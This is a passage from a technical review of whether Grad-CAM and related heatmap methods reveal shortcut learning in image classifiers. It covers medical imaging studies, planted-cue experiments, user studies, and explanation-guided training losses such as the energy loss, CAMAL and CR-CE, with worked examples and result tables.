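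The Grad-CAM results in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* are less definite. For correctly identified COVID-19 cases at a hospital trust in Leeds, the maps mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. Finer maps, made from the gradients at each pixel, also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. The researchers call these only possible shortcuts. Their suspicion is reasonable because sicker patients have more tubes and wires, but confirming it would require erasing the devices from the images.

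### Dark corners in pictures of moles

In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) applied Grad-CAM to classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. They trained 30 networks on different samples of a public collection with 614 melanomas and 5,403 moles, and tested them on pictures of 200 melanomas and 200 moles. The average AUC was 0.85 and varied little between networks.

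Their heatmaps differed more. For one melanoma, a network with an AUC of 0.85 gave the correct answer with 99.9% confidence. Another network with the same AUC classified it as a harmless mole with 99.6% confidence, and its heatmap highlighted the dark corners of the picture. Young and colleagues conclude that the second network had learned to use the corners. Kernel SHAP, a faster approximation of SHAP, supported this conclusion.

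Agreement between two methods is better evidence than one heatmap, but the team didn't crop or fill in the corners to see whether the diagnosis changed. They also had no pictures from an outside clinic, so we don't know whether the network would have done worse on pictures without dark corners. Similar edits would show whether rulers and coloured patches affect the diagnosis. For example, pasting a patch beside a melanoma would show whether the patch makes the classifier more likely to label the mole harmless.

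Most of the Grad-CAM maps didn't show anything so clear. In one picture, the highlight covered almost the whole mole, an explanation that Young and colleagues call clinically meaningless. They therefore suggest that a highlight on something irrelevant could be a reason to ignore the prediction, but that a highlight on the mole shouldn't reassure anyone. This is a sensible way to flag pictures for a second look, but ignoring those predictions would also discard some good ones, because Grad-CAM can highlight regions that a network doesn't use.

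### Comparing the maps with radiologists' markings

Radiologists' markings of where the disease is make it easier to judge whether a heatmap falls on it. *Solving the 'black box'*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a benchmark for this by Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford and New York University. They tested seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, on three types of convolutional network, using an ensemble of 30 networks for each combination.

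An earlier version of the work tested only Grad-CAM, using 30 DenseNet-121 networks and 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark. These three also marked the most representative point for each finding. The team then scored them and Grad-CAM in the pointing game, using the first two radiologists' outlines as the target.

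| Finding | Grad-CAM hits | Radiologists' hits |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 90% | 97% |
| Widening of the central chest | 76% | 95% |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 62% | 51% |
| Collapsed lung | 40% | 100% |
| Lung lesion | 22% | 86% |

The radiologists did better on nine of the ten findings. The exception was consolidation, where the difference was not statistically significant. Consolidation often appears in several places, so limiting the radiologists to one point may have been unfair. The collapsed-lung result comes from only 11 images.

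Overlap with the outlines was lower still. Grad-CAM reached an average IoU of 0.28 for an enlarged heart, compared with 0.71 for the radiologists, and only 0.03 for lung lesions. The maps did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places, and they often merged separate patches of disease into one large blob.

A map can miss a lesion because the network used something else, because the method put the highlight in the wrong place, or because the grid is too coarse to show it. The coarse grid is a better explanation here than averaging the gradients, which is unlikely to be the main problem because it changes nothing at the last layer of a standard DenseNet. The researchers describe enlarging a 14 by 14 grid to fit X-rays about 2,000 pixels across, so each cell covers about 140 pixels in each direction. The map therefore can't tightly outline a small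 lesion, however well the network detects it.

The grid may not fully explain the poor overlap. Overlap was somewhat better when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.29 across all findings, as we'd expect if some of the poor maps came from networks that hadn't really found the disease. Small lesions are also harder to detect, so other cues can improve a network's predictions more in those cases. Overlap alone can't separate these explanations, and the benchmark didn't test them by editing the images.

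The benchmark also tested the networks on images from the same collection they were trained on. It measures how well the maps locate disease in familiar data, so we can't infer from it how the maps would behave at another hospital.

### Recent studies that report Grad-CAM

Medical papers still often use Grad-CAM only as an illustration. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, published in August 2026, found Grad-CAM in 31 of the 127 studies it covered, typically as pictures of where the model was focusing.

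In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (July 2026), Sadib, Mukit and colleagues trained five networks to recognise cancer in ultrasound pictures of thyroid nodules, which are lumps in a gland in the neck. The AUC was 0.94 on the dataset they used for training and 0.79 on a second one. The average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequency of cancer grew from about 1 percentage point to 19. The system sends a picture to a radiologist instead of making a recommendation when its prediction is too uncertain, and the share of pictures it sent rose from 31% to 84%.

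The team didn't use Grad-CAM to produce these results. They drew maps from one of the five networks as a qualitative illustration, so we can't use the maps to explain why performance fell. Cancers make up 71.5% of the first dataset and 38.4% of the second, and the researchers cropped the pictures around the nodules differently in each. Both datasets include the nodules' positions, so the team could have measured whether the highlighted areas moved away from the nodules on the second dataset.

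Other recent studies do quantify what their heatmaps highlight. In *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray study from May 2026, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps. They judged that 93% of the highlights fell at least partly on the lungs or chest, and that 9% of the maps highlighted an artefact. The first criterion is easy to meet because the chest fills most of a chest X-ray. The review also excluded images that the network had misclassified, where a shortcut is most likely to do harm.

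*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, from February 2026, reports much closer agreement with radiologists than the X-ray benchmark found for lung lesions, though the images and networks are too different for a direct comparison. On 912 CT images, the heatmaps had an average IoU of 0.72 with the radiologists' outlines, and the brightest point was on the lesion 91% of the time.

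Three radiologists also read these CT pictures twice, first without the heatmaps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Some of the improvement may come from seeing the same pictures a second time. The improvement also doesn't show that the heatmaps accurately reflected what the network used, because a map that points to the tumour can help a radiologist even if the network based its answer on something else.

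## Can a person find an unsuspected shortcut by looking at heatmaps?

A researcher who suspects that a classifier relies on laterality markers can draw heatmaps for X-rays that contain a marker and check whether the corners are highlighted. Someone without that suspicion has a harder task, because they have to come across pictures that contain the marker, notice the highlight and work out why it matters. People also use heatmaps to predict which new pictures a classifier will get wrong. Evidence that heatmaps help people confirm a suspected shortcut doesn't show that heatmaps help them find one they didn't suspect, or predict errors.

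### Choosing the better of two networks

The most favourable evidence comes from a user study in the original Grad-CAM paper. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 paid online workers a map from each of two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, for pictures that both had classified correctly, and asked which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable, the average rating was 1.27 for Guided Grad-CAM maps and 1.00 for Guided Backpropagation maps.

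The workers tended to pick the better network, and they had only the explanations to go on because the predictions were identical. But the study didn't test whether they could find a shortcut. Neither network had a known one, and the workers compared two networks, whereas someone checking a new classifier often has only one. The workers also saw only pictures that both networks got right, where a shortcut would have done no harm.

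The rating for Guided Backpropagation makes the preference harder to interpret. In the 2018 sanity checks, this method's maps hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized, yet workers shown such maps rated VGG-16 a full point higher. Guided Grad-CAM increased that difference by only 0.27. The workers may have responded partly to how crisp each architecture's maps look, regardless of what the network had learned.

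In a companion test, 43 workers looked at maps for pictures containing two kinds of object and said which object each map was for. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation, compared with 50% for guessing.

The doctor-and-nurse classifier comes closer to a real discovery, because Selvaraju and colleagues say they found the gender cue by looking at the heatmaps. But gender stereotypes in training data were already a familiar problem, so the researchers had some idea of what to look for. This is also only one success, and we don't know how often similar inspections miss a shortcut.

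### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested more directly whether explanation methods can reveal a shortcut the user doesn't suspect. (Julius Adebayo also led the 2018 sanity checks.) They imagine an engineer who receives a network that recognises knee arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray. She doesn't know about the tag.

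The researchers used hand X-rays sorted into five age bands, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dog breeds. They added one of three cues to the training pictures of a single class: a small text tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For example, every hand X-ray from a child before puberty might carry the tag "MGH". They then trained small convolutional networks and ResNet-50s in the ordinary way.

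To check that a network relied on the cue, they added the cue to pictures that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. They then counted how many switched to the class with the planted cue. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% switched. A "normal" network had to stay below 10% for every class and all three cues.

They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network using the structural similarity index. As a rule of thumb, they counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

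| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network, tag present, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tag present, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal networks, tag present | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Spurious and normal networks, tag absent | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

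All four methods score individual pixels. Gradient uses the size of the class score's gradient at each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over 50 noisy copies of the picture. Integrated Gradients works like the Expected Gradients of the COVID-19 study but starts from a single black picture. The team chose these four methods, which did not include Grad-CAM, because they had ranked highest in its earlier tests with known cues.

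The top row covers an engineer who already suspects the tag and looks at pictures that contain it. The maps highlighted the tag moderately to strongly, so they could support her suspicion. But the maps of normal networks that didn't use the tag also highlighted it, so a bright tag in such a map is poor evidence that the network relies on it. The problem was worse for dog breeds, where the plain gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71).

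The results for stripes were similar. Background blur was harder to detect, and all four methods did poorly at showing that a network relied on it, even when the researchers knew it did. Even a perfect map would only highlight the background, so the viewer would still have to guess that the blur mattered rather than the scenery. Adebayo and colleagues cite an earlier assessment by Yilun Zhou and others that also found attribution methods ineffective for cues people can't readily see.

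The bottom row is meant to represent an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at pictures without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods would not alert her. This follows if the two networks' maps look alike, as they do for Guided Backpropagation. For the other three methods, the maps did differ, since their similarity is weak by the team's own rule of thumb. The engineer might still miss the problem, because she has no normal network to compare with, and two normal networks might also produce quite different maps. These figures therefore don't settle whether those three methods would alert her.

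A heatmap also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, which supports the same conclusion. Adebayo and colleagues advise drawing maps for pictures that contain the suspected cue, and for the class that the cue favours. The class matters because the waterbird heatmap for the duck on land didn't show the land that caused the error. But a person can follow this advice only if they already suspect a cue.

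Two other kinds of explanation had the same weakness. In TCAV, a user supplies example pictures of a concept, such as "hospital tag", and the software measures how sensitive a class score is to it. This worked for the tag and the stripes but not for the blur. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they saw nothing wrong in the scores. The other method ranks training pictures by their influence on a prediction. It brought up pictures with the cue only if someone chose a test picture that also had it.

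### What 200 people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious cues. They showed each participant either one type of explanation or only the predictions.

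| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, no warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

These median ratings support the paper's main conclusion that nobody reliably rejected the spurious classifier without a warning. With a warning, only the TCAV group did so. The heatmaps may still have helped a little. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the spurious classifier a median rating of 3 and the normal one a 4, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The paper marks the lower rating as statistically significant.

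A rating of 3 suggests hesitation, but we can't tell from it whether anyone identified the cue. The medians are also noisy. People who received a warning but no explanation gave the spurious classifier a higher median rating than the normal one, so it's risky to read much into a one-point difference.

The study didn't include Grad-CAM, which produces much coarser maps, so its false-alarm figures may not apply. The problems with absent cues and blur do apply to Grad-CAM, because they affect any method that only shows where the evidence is. Coarse maps could also make a small tag harder to identify.

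### Predicting errors on new data

If background shortcuts cause many of a classifier's errors on new data, its heatmaps might highlight the background more when it is wrong. Paul (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, training networks on one of three collections of rice-leaf photographs and testing them on another. One collection has white studio backgrounds, and the other two were photographed in the field. The average macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each class equal weight, fell from 0.72 within a collection to 0.44 across collections.

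Paul drew Grad-CAM maps for 12 cross-collection predictions and measured their average brightness near the edges of the picture. A score of 1 means the edges are as bright as in a uniform map. The score averaged 0.875 for the six correct predictions and 0.765 for the six incorrect ones, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.462). The reported test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.39 instead, which is also not significant.

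Twelve pictures are too few to show that heatmaps and errors are unrelated. The scores varied widely within each group, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from −0.24 to 0.46. Incorrect predictions could have noticeably more edge highlighting in general, or much less. Samples this small give a good chance of detecting a difference only if the true gap is nearly two standard deviations or more. Twelve pictures also can't cover the study's 18 combinations of network, training collection and test collection.

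Paul acknowledges the small sample but considers it a more fundamental problem that the correct predictions had brighter edges. This gives the direction of the difference too much weight, because a sample too small to show that a difference exists is also too small to show its direction.

The edge of a picture is also a poor stand-in for the background. Paul counted everything within 15% of the boundary as the edge, which is 51% of the picture. A long rice leaf can run through that area, and soil or white paper can lie in the middle. Measuring how much of each heatmap fell outside the leaf would have been a better test, and Paul had already used software to separate the leaves from their backgrounds for another experiment.

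In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) trained detectors of AI-generated art on pictures from older image generators and tested them on pictures from a newer one, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They found that Grad-CAM activation was weaker and more diffuse when the detectors mistook a generated picture for human art. If the maps were for the "AI-generated" class, some weakening would be expected, because a low score for a class usually goes with a weak map before rescaling. A heatmap would be useful for predicting errors only if it identified them better than the detector's own score does.

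### How papers choose their examples

Papers that introduce a new training method often include a few heatmaps as evidence that the method makes the model use the right parts of the image. The choice of examples can make this evidence look much stronger than it is.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) compares Group DRO, which trains a network to reduce its loss on the worst-performing group, with a new method that is also designed to withstand changes within a group. On a version of Waterbirds in which the waterbirds on land are waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test, worst-group accuracy is 93.7% for the new method and 91.7% for Group DRO. On a similarly altered version of CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the figures are 72.1% and 59.8%.

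The heatmaps in the paper's appendix come only from pictures that Group DRO misclassified and the new method got right. Jo and colleagues say these maps confirm that their model is less prone to misleading features. But the figure leaves out pictures that both methods got right, that both got wrong, and that only Group DRO got right.

Suppose a baseline misclassifies 83 of 1,000 pictures and a new method misclassifies 63. The new method may have corrected 40 of the old errors and introduced 20 new ones. A figure that uses only examples from those 40 will favour the new method. Someone defending the baseline could pick examples from the 20 new errors and might produce an equally convincing figure.

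The interpretation of the examples is also flexible. For the birds, Jo and colleagues treat a broad highlight over the wings, beak and feet as a strength and a narrow highlight as a weakness. For the portraits, where the task is to recognise blond hair, they prefer a highlight concentrated on the hair. Both readings are plausible, but they don't state in advance which pattern would count against the method. In the appendix, they also don't name the class that each map explains. If it is each model's predicted class, the maps could differ simply because the models predicted different labels.

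None of this undermines the accuracy results, which cover whole test groups, but the heatmaps add very little to them. A random sample of heatmaps that included each method's successes and failures would be more informative, especially with a score for every picture.

### Scoring every picture

Serianni and colleagues developed such a score, called Attention-IoU. Ordinary IoU needs a sharp outline, so a researcher has to choose a brightness threshold for the heatmap. Attention-IoU uses all the brightness values instead. It first rescales both the heatmap and the object mask so that their cells add up to 1. If the rescaled values in a cell are *h* for the heatmap and *m* for the mask, the score is

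Attention-IoU = Σ hm / Σ ((h + m)/2)²

with both sums taken over all cells. Identical maps score 1, and maps that don't overlap score 0. For the duck on water, the mask is [1, 0; 0, 0] and the heatmap [1, 0; 1, 1], which gives a score of 0.67. Only a third of the heatmap's brightness is on the duck, so the score shouldn't be read as the share that falls on the object.

In Serianni and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, raising the match between bird and background from 50% to 100% lowered the average score for the bird from 0.72 to 0.42 and worst-group accuracy from 81% to 21%. Accuracy fell by 74% of its starting value and the score by 42%, although the team says the two decreases mirror each other almost exactly.

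Serianni and colleagues found a much weaker relationship on CelebA, with no strong correlation between the score and worst-group accuracy across 17 attributes with suitable masks. The "wearing lipstick" classifier had fairly high worst-group accuracy, even though its heatmaps highlighted the eyes, nose and hair as well as the mouth. Its heatmaps were very similar to those for the dataset's "male" label, with an Attention-IoU of 0.94.

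Comparing heatmaps for two labels can also raise a new suspicion. Blond hair and wavy hair were about equally correlated with the "male" label, but the heatmaps for blond hair were more like those for "male". When Serianni and colleagues changed the training data to weaken each correlation, the similarity fell for wavy hair but not for blond hair. They suggest that some unlabelled feature links blond hair to the "male" label, though the maps can't show what it is.

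The same comparison can also mislead. The heatmaps for eyeglasses were very similar to those for "male", with a score of 0.86, although the labels were only weakly correlated. When the team trained new "male" classifiers only on people wearing glasses, the highlight moved from the eyes to the mouth. The original heatmaps were similar because both classifiers used features around the eyes, but not necessarily the same ones.

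Attention-IoU needs a mask or a second label for comparison. In *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, Dammu and Shah (2023) try to avoid this by building the comparison map from the classifier itself. For each class, they train a second, simpler model to predict from the feature maps whether the classifier was right or wrong. They then replace Grad-CAM's weights with SHAP values, which measure how much each feature map contributes to that prediction. The resulting map is supposed to highlight robust features, and a large difference from the ordinary Grad-CAM map flags a possible shortcut.

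The method flagged roughly 35% to 40% of the pictures in each test set. Examples included tennis courts for "racquet" and railway tracks for "train". The software can also retrieve other pictures that strongly activate the same feature map, so a person can review them as a group. Nobody had checked how many flagged pictures involved a shortcut, so the error rate is unknown.

Treating features that predict correct answers as robust is also a problem. On data like Waterbirds, a classifier that uses the water will usually be right about ducks on water, so the second model may learn to treat water as a robust feature. Dammu and Shah acknowledge that this can happen when a cue is very common and has few counterexamples. The method may therefore miss the shortcuts that work most often on the training data.

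### Changing the picture and measuring the output

Adebayo and colleagues determined which of their networks relied on a cue by adding the cue and counting the predictions that changed, not by using heatmaps. This kind of test, called an intervention, is stronger than a heatmap because it measures the cue's effect directly.

For a picture *x* and an edited copy *x′*, the effect of the edit is f(x) − f(x′), where *f* can be a logit, the gap between two logits, or a probability. In the duck example, replacing the water with land lowers the waterbird logit from 3 to −1, so the effect is 4. Averaging over many pictures shows how large the effect usually is, and counting changed predictions shows how often it is large enough to change the model's answer.

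Replacing the whole background can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, because the researcher doesn't need to know whether the network uses the water, a boat or the horizon. Heatmaps and smaller edits can then help identify which part it uses. Pasting an object into a new scene can leave unnatural edges that might themselves change predictions, so the test needs a control. One control is to swap one lake for another, which creates the same kind of edges as swapping a lake for a forest. If the forest changes many more predictions than the second lake does, the type of background probably matters.

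This test will miss cues on the object itself, such as the hairstyles of the doctors and nurses. It can also miss cues spread across the whole picture, such as the effects of a hospital's image processing.

Removing the object, as in the Hard ImageNet tests, shows only whether the model can classify the image from the surroundings alone. Even if it can't, the background can still change its prediction when the object is hard to recognise.

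In a vision transformer, a researcher can delete the tokens for background patches before the first layer. No information from those patches reaches the prediction, and there is no grey fill that could itself affect the result. But a network trained only on complete images may respond oddly to missing patches, so deleting the same number of randomly chosen tokens is a useful comparison.

In the rice-leaf study, Paul also blacked out everything except the leaves, then trained and tested the networks again across the three collections. Macro-F1 rose by an average of 0.066 over 36 comparisons, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). A second way of separating the leaves from the background gave a gain of 0.040 (p = 0.32).

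These results are more informative than the 12 heatmaps, and they suggest that backgrounds may account for some of the poor transfer between collections. But Paul trained new networks on the altered pictures, so the results don't show how much the original networks relied on the background. Testing the original networks on the same leaves with different backgrounds would show that.

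## Does training with object masks make models more accurate on shifted images?

Someone who has found a background shortcut can retrain the network on more balanced pictures, as Selvaraju and colleagues did with the doctors and nurses. If balanced pictures are hard to collect, they can instead use masks to mark the object in training pictures. Explanation-guided training computes a heatmap for each marked picture and increases the loss when the heatmap highlights areas outside the mask. The trained network doesn't need masks to classify new pictures.

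### Adding a penalty to the loss

Most versions follow the same recipe:

loss = classification loss + λ · penalty

The classification loss is usually cross-entropy. The penalty grows with the amount of attribution outside the mask, and the researcher chooses its weight, λ. If λ is too small, the penalty can have little effect on training. If it is too large, the network may classify images poorly even though its heatmaps stay mostly inside the mask.

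An early and influential version comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They penalised input gradients, which measure how fast the logarithm of the predicted probabilities changes as each input changes. If the mask M is 1 for relevant pixels and 0 for the rest, the penalty is

penalty = Σ (1 − M) · (input gradient)²

The factor 1 − M removes the relevant pixels from the sum, and squaring makes positive and negative gradients count equally. If the penalty reaches zero, a tiny change to any background pixel leaves the prediction almost unchanged, though replacing a whole lake in the background might still change it.

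Ross and colleagues report that models trained with the penalty generalised much better when test conditions differed from training. They also used the penalty without annotations to produce several classifiers with different decision rules.

Later methods replace the input gradient with another heatmap, often Grad-CAM. The heatmap must be differentiable because training requires calculating how a small change in each weight would alter it. This rules out methods like LIME.

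### The energy loss, with boxes for 1% of the pictures

Masks take a long time to draw, so Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used bounding boxes, which are quicker. A box also contains some background, so a penalty that pushes the heatmap to fill the box would reward the wrong thing. Their energy loss avoids this:

energy loss = − (positive attribution inside the box) / (all positive attribution)

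The heatmap for the duck on water is [1, 0; 1, 1]. A box around the duck's cell contains one third of the total brightness, so the energy loss is −0.33. The best possible loss is −1, which the network can reach by using only the duck's head.

The team compared this loss with three others on PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, two collections of everyday photographs. The L1 loss, which averages the absolute difference between the heatmap and the box, produced the best IoU, as expected for a loss that rewards filling the box. The energy loss put the largest share of attribution inside the boxes for a given level of classification performance, and it worked almost as well when the team enlarged the training boxes by up to 50%. With boxes for only 25 VOC pictures, 1% of the training set, the share inside rose by up to 23 percentage points.

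Those tests used images similar to the training images. To test accuracy under distribution shift, Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, where every training image shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. They supplied bounding boxes for a random 1% of the training images. The table gives accuracy for the two pairings absent from training and for the whole test set.

| Network and heatmap | Training | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | All test pictures |
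|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, input pixels | Ordinary | 37.2% | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| B-cos, input pixels | Energy loss | 40.4% | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 39.6% | 53.7% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-50, input pixels | Energy loss | 42.4% | 47.9% | 71.2% |
| ResNet-50, last layer | Energy loss | 56.1% | 60.7% | 78.1% |

B-cos networks are built so that their heatmaps account for each pixel's contribution to the score. The paper's main text gives only the B-cos results and treats waterbirds on land as the worst group, which makes the improvement look like 13 points. But landbirds on water did worse both before and after guidance, so by the usual definition, worst-group accuracy rose only about 3 points, from 37.2% to 40.4%.

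The ordinary ResNet-50 improved more when the penalty acted on its last layer, where the heatmap is nearly the same as Grad-CAM's apart from the ReLU. Worst-group accuracy rose from 39.6% to 56.1%. That is a large gain for roughly 50 boxes, but accuracy varied considerably between runs and is still only slightly better than guessing between two classes. Guiding the same network at the input pixels made it less accurate on images of waterbirds on land.

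A second experiment shows that the penalty can steer a network towards either the bird or the scenery. The two always match in the training set, so the same labels can also mean "land" and "water". The team scored the networks on the scenery and penalised attribution inside the box instead of outside it. The B-cos network's overall accuracy rose from 80.1% to 83.6%, so its gains in the bird task probably did not come just from adding another term to the loss. For the last layer of ResNet-50, the gain was under one point.

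The team also avoided tuning on shifted images. The published validation set contains all four pairings, so they replaced it with one that has only the two familiar ones. This meant they chose settings the way someone who had never seen the shifted data would have to.

### CAMAL

CAMAL, the method of Hundal and colleagues, uses full object masks and a Grad-CAM heatmap for the correct class, with values between 0 and 1. Let α be the heatmap's mean value inside the mask and β its mean value outside. The training loss is

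loss = cross-entropy + λ · (β − α)

with λ set to 1 in the experiments. For the duck on water, α is 1 and β is 2/3, the mean of 0, 1 and 1, so the added term is −0.33.

This equals the energy loss in this example, but the two can differ. A heatmap that lights up only the head of a large duck gives the best possible energy loss, while CAMAL's α stays low until the whole duck is bright. Hundal and colleagues chose this because they think reliable decisions should draw on the entire object. They acknowledge that other researchers consider part of the object enough.

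Computing Grad-CAM at every training step could be very slow if each picture needed its own backward pass. Instead, the team adds up the correct-class logits of all the pictures in a batch and runs one backward pass from the total. No picture's logit depends on another picture's feature maps, so the gradients stay separate. The extra training time ranged from almost nothing for ResNet-18 to about 73% for one of the EfficientNets.

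The tests covered six networks and three datasets: breast ultrasound images, 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and 102 kinds of flowers. CAMAL moved the heatmaps much closer to the object masks. For ResNet-18 on the pets, the average IoU with the masks was 67.1%, compared with 2.5% for the same network guided by regions that CLIP derived from text. In a separate comparison, the average was 67.2% with CAMAL and 10.8% with ordinary training.

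The other networks could have scored this low even if their heatmaps were mostly on the object, because the team kept only the parts of each heatmap above 0.7 before computing the IoU. A bright spot that covers a tenth of a dog and nothing else would have an IoU of 10%, about the same as with ordinary training. CAMAL trains the heatmap to fill the mask, so this measure favours it.

Accuracy changed much less than IoU. CAMAL was more accurate than ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, and about 3 points more accurate on average across all 18. It beat the text-derived guidance in only half of the combinations, and by about 1 point on average, despite the large difference in IoU. Hundal and colleagues conclude that the main benefit is in the heatmaps and that the gains in task performance are "more modest and context-dependent".

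None of these tests involved a distribution shift, so they don't show whether CAMAL helps on shifted pictures. The team used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides a dataset into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine, so the test pictures always came from the same source as the training pictures. Experiments with agents playing the video game Doom also used the same environments for training and testing, and the improvement in score was not statistically significant.

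### Changing cross-entropy itself

Setpal and Liu tested their method directly on shifted images. They object to the usual recipe because cross-entropy rewards the use of a background cell that helps the correct class, while the penalty discourages it, and λ determines which effect is stronger. Their alternative, Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy (CR-CE), removes the reward and has no λ.

The derivation starts with their ContrastiveCAMs, which show how each cell favoured one class over another. For the correct class *t* and another class *k*, the cells of C(t, k) add up to the gap between the two logits. Splitting that sum into object and background cells turns ordinary cross-entropy into

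loss = log Σₖ exp( − Σ_object C(t, k) − Σ_background C(t, k) )

A positive number in any cell lowers this loss, whether it comes from the object or the background. CR-CE changes only the background part:

loss = log Σₖ exp( − Σ_object C(t, k) + Σ_background |C(t, k)| )

Background evidence now raises the loss whichever class it favours, so the best value for a background cell is zero. Evidence from the object affects the loss as before.

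The duck on water shows the difference. If the landbird logit is zero everywhere, the contrast between the two classes is just the waterbird map.

| Network | Contrast map | Ordinary cross-entropy | CR-CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the duck and the water | [1, 0; 1, 1] | 0.05 | 1.31 |
| Uses only the duck | [1, 0; 0, 0] | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The network that uses the water has a lower loss in ordinary training, because the water makes it more confident in the right answer. With CR-CE, the network that uses only the duck has the lower loss.

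With two classes, CR-CE equals the ordinary loss the network would have if every background cell kept its strength but counted against the correct class. For the duck, the contrast map would become [1, 0; −1, −1], which gives a loss of 1.31. Training therefore prepares the network for images whose background counts entirely against the correct class, which is close to what happens in the shifted half of Waterbirds-100.

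Waterbirds-100 comes with object masks. For Spawrious and ImageNet, Setpal and Liu generated masks with existing segmentation models. With the new loss, the background's average share of the heatmap attribution on the ResNet-50 with a 7-by-7 grid fell from 46% to 13% on Waterbirds-100 and from 32% to 15% on ImageNet-BG. The loss is designed to reduce nearly the same quantity, so accuracy is the more independent test.

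### How the methods compare on shifted pictures

Setpal and Liu compared CR-CE with ordinary training and five other methods, using the same masks for all of them. GALS normally guides Grad-CAM with regions derived from text, but here it used the masks instead. Causal feature alignment uses the masks to transform the images or the network's internal features, rather than acting on heatmaps. Context masking is simpler and trains only on the object, with the background blanked out. The other two methods are the energy loss and an attention branch network, which adds a module that finds the important regions. The table below omits the attention branch network because its design requires a finer grid.

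The table gives accuracy for ResNet-50 with a 7-by-7 grid. "Spawrious" means the hard many-to-many version of that dataset. Spawrious and ImageNet-BG both consist of shifted images.

| Training | Waterbirds-100, no shift | Waterbirds-100, shifted | ImageNet, no shift | ImageNet-BG | Spawrious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 41.7% | 82.9% | 74.8% | 81.5% |
| GALS | 97.5% | 54.5% | 82.7% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
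| Energy loss | 96.4% | 51.3% | 82.9% | 74.8% | 81.2% |
| Causal feature alignment | 93.4% | 72.7% | 82.7% | 73.9% | 81.8% |
| Context masking | 91.2% | 61.7% | 80.2% | 72.9% | 78.5% |
| CR-CE | 94.4% | 73.3% | 81.9% | 75.8% | 87.5% |

Every method improved accuracy on the shifted Waterbirds-100 images, and CR-CE gained nearly 32 points. On ImageNet-BG, CR-CE gained about 1 point over ordinary training, the energy loss made no difference, and the other three methods in the table did worse.

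Even on Waterbirds-100, the CR-CE network probably still used the background. The birds are pasted onto the backgrounds, so a network that ignored the background should do about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar pairings of the two. CR-CE scored 94.4% on familiar pairings and 73.3% on unfamiliar ones.

CR-CE's 0.6-point lead over causal feature alignment on Waterbirds-100 is also too small to mean much, since CR-CE's own results had a standard deviation of 4.4 points over three runs. On this dataset, giving the model the bird's location may matter more than using a heatmap to do so. However, causal feature alignment didn't transfer as well. It made little difference on Spawrious and reduced accuracy on ImageNet-BG.

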